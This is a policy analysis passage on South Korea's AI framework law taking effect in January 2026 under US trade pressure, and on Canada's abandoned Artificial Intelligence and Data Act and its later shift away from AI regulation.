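South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, and it took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. The law requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage AI's risks in fields such as health care and lending. Fines are at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose them for at least the first year.

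South Korea was under heavy American trade pressure throughout this period. In a November 2025 joint statement, it promised that its laws on digital services, including platform rules and network usage fees, would not discriminate against US companies. The two governments did not mention the AI law. South Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready, which is enough to explain the grace period.

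South Korea brought a general AI law into force while it depended on American troops and was negotiating over tariffs. American officials may not have minded much, because the fines are small. They had objected far more strongly to South Korea's plans for regulating platforms, and they obtained a written promise on those plans.

### Canada's abandoned AI bill

The Canadian government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. Critics called it vague, and business and civil rights groups attacked it for opposite reasons. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office. The suspension ended all unfinished bills.

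The next government chose not to revive it. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on economic benefits. He noted that neither the United States nor China wanted constraints on AI. This is a kind of American influence, because a country of 40 million people may see little point in strict rules if the two largest developers of AI reject them. But Solomon was responding to US domestic policy, and would have faced the same problem if no American official had ever raised Canada's AI policy.
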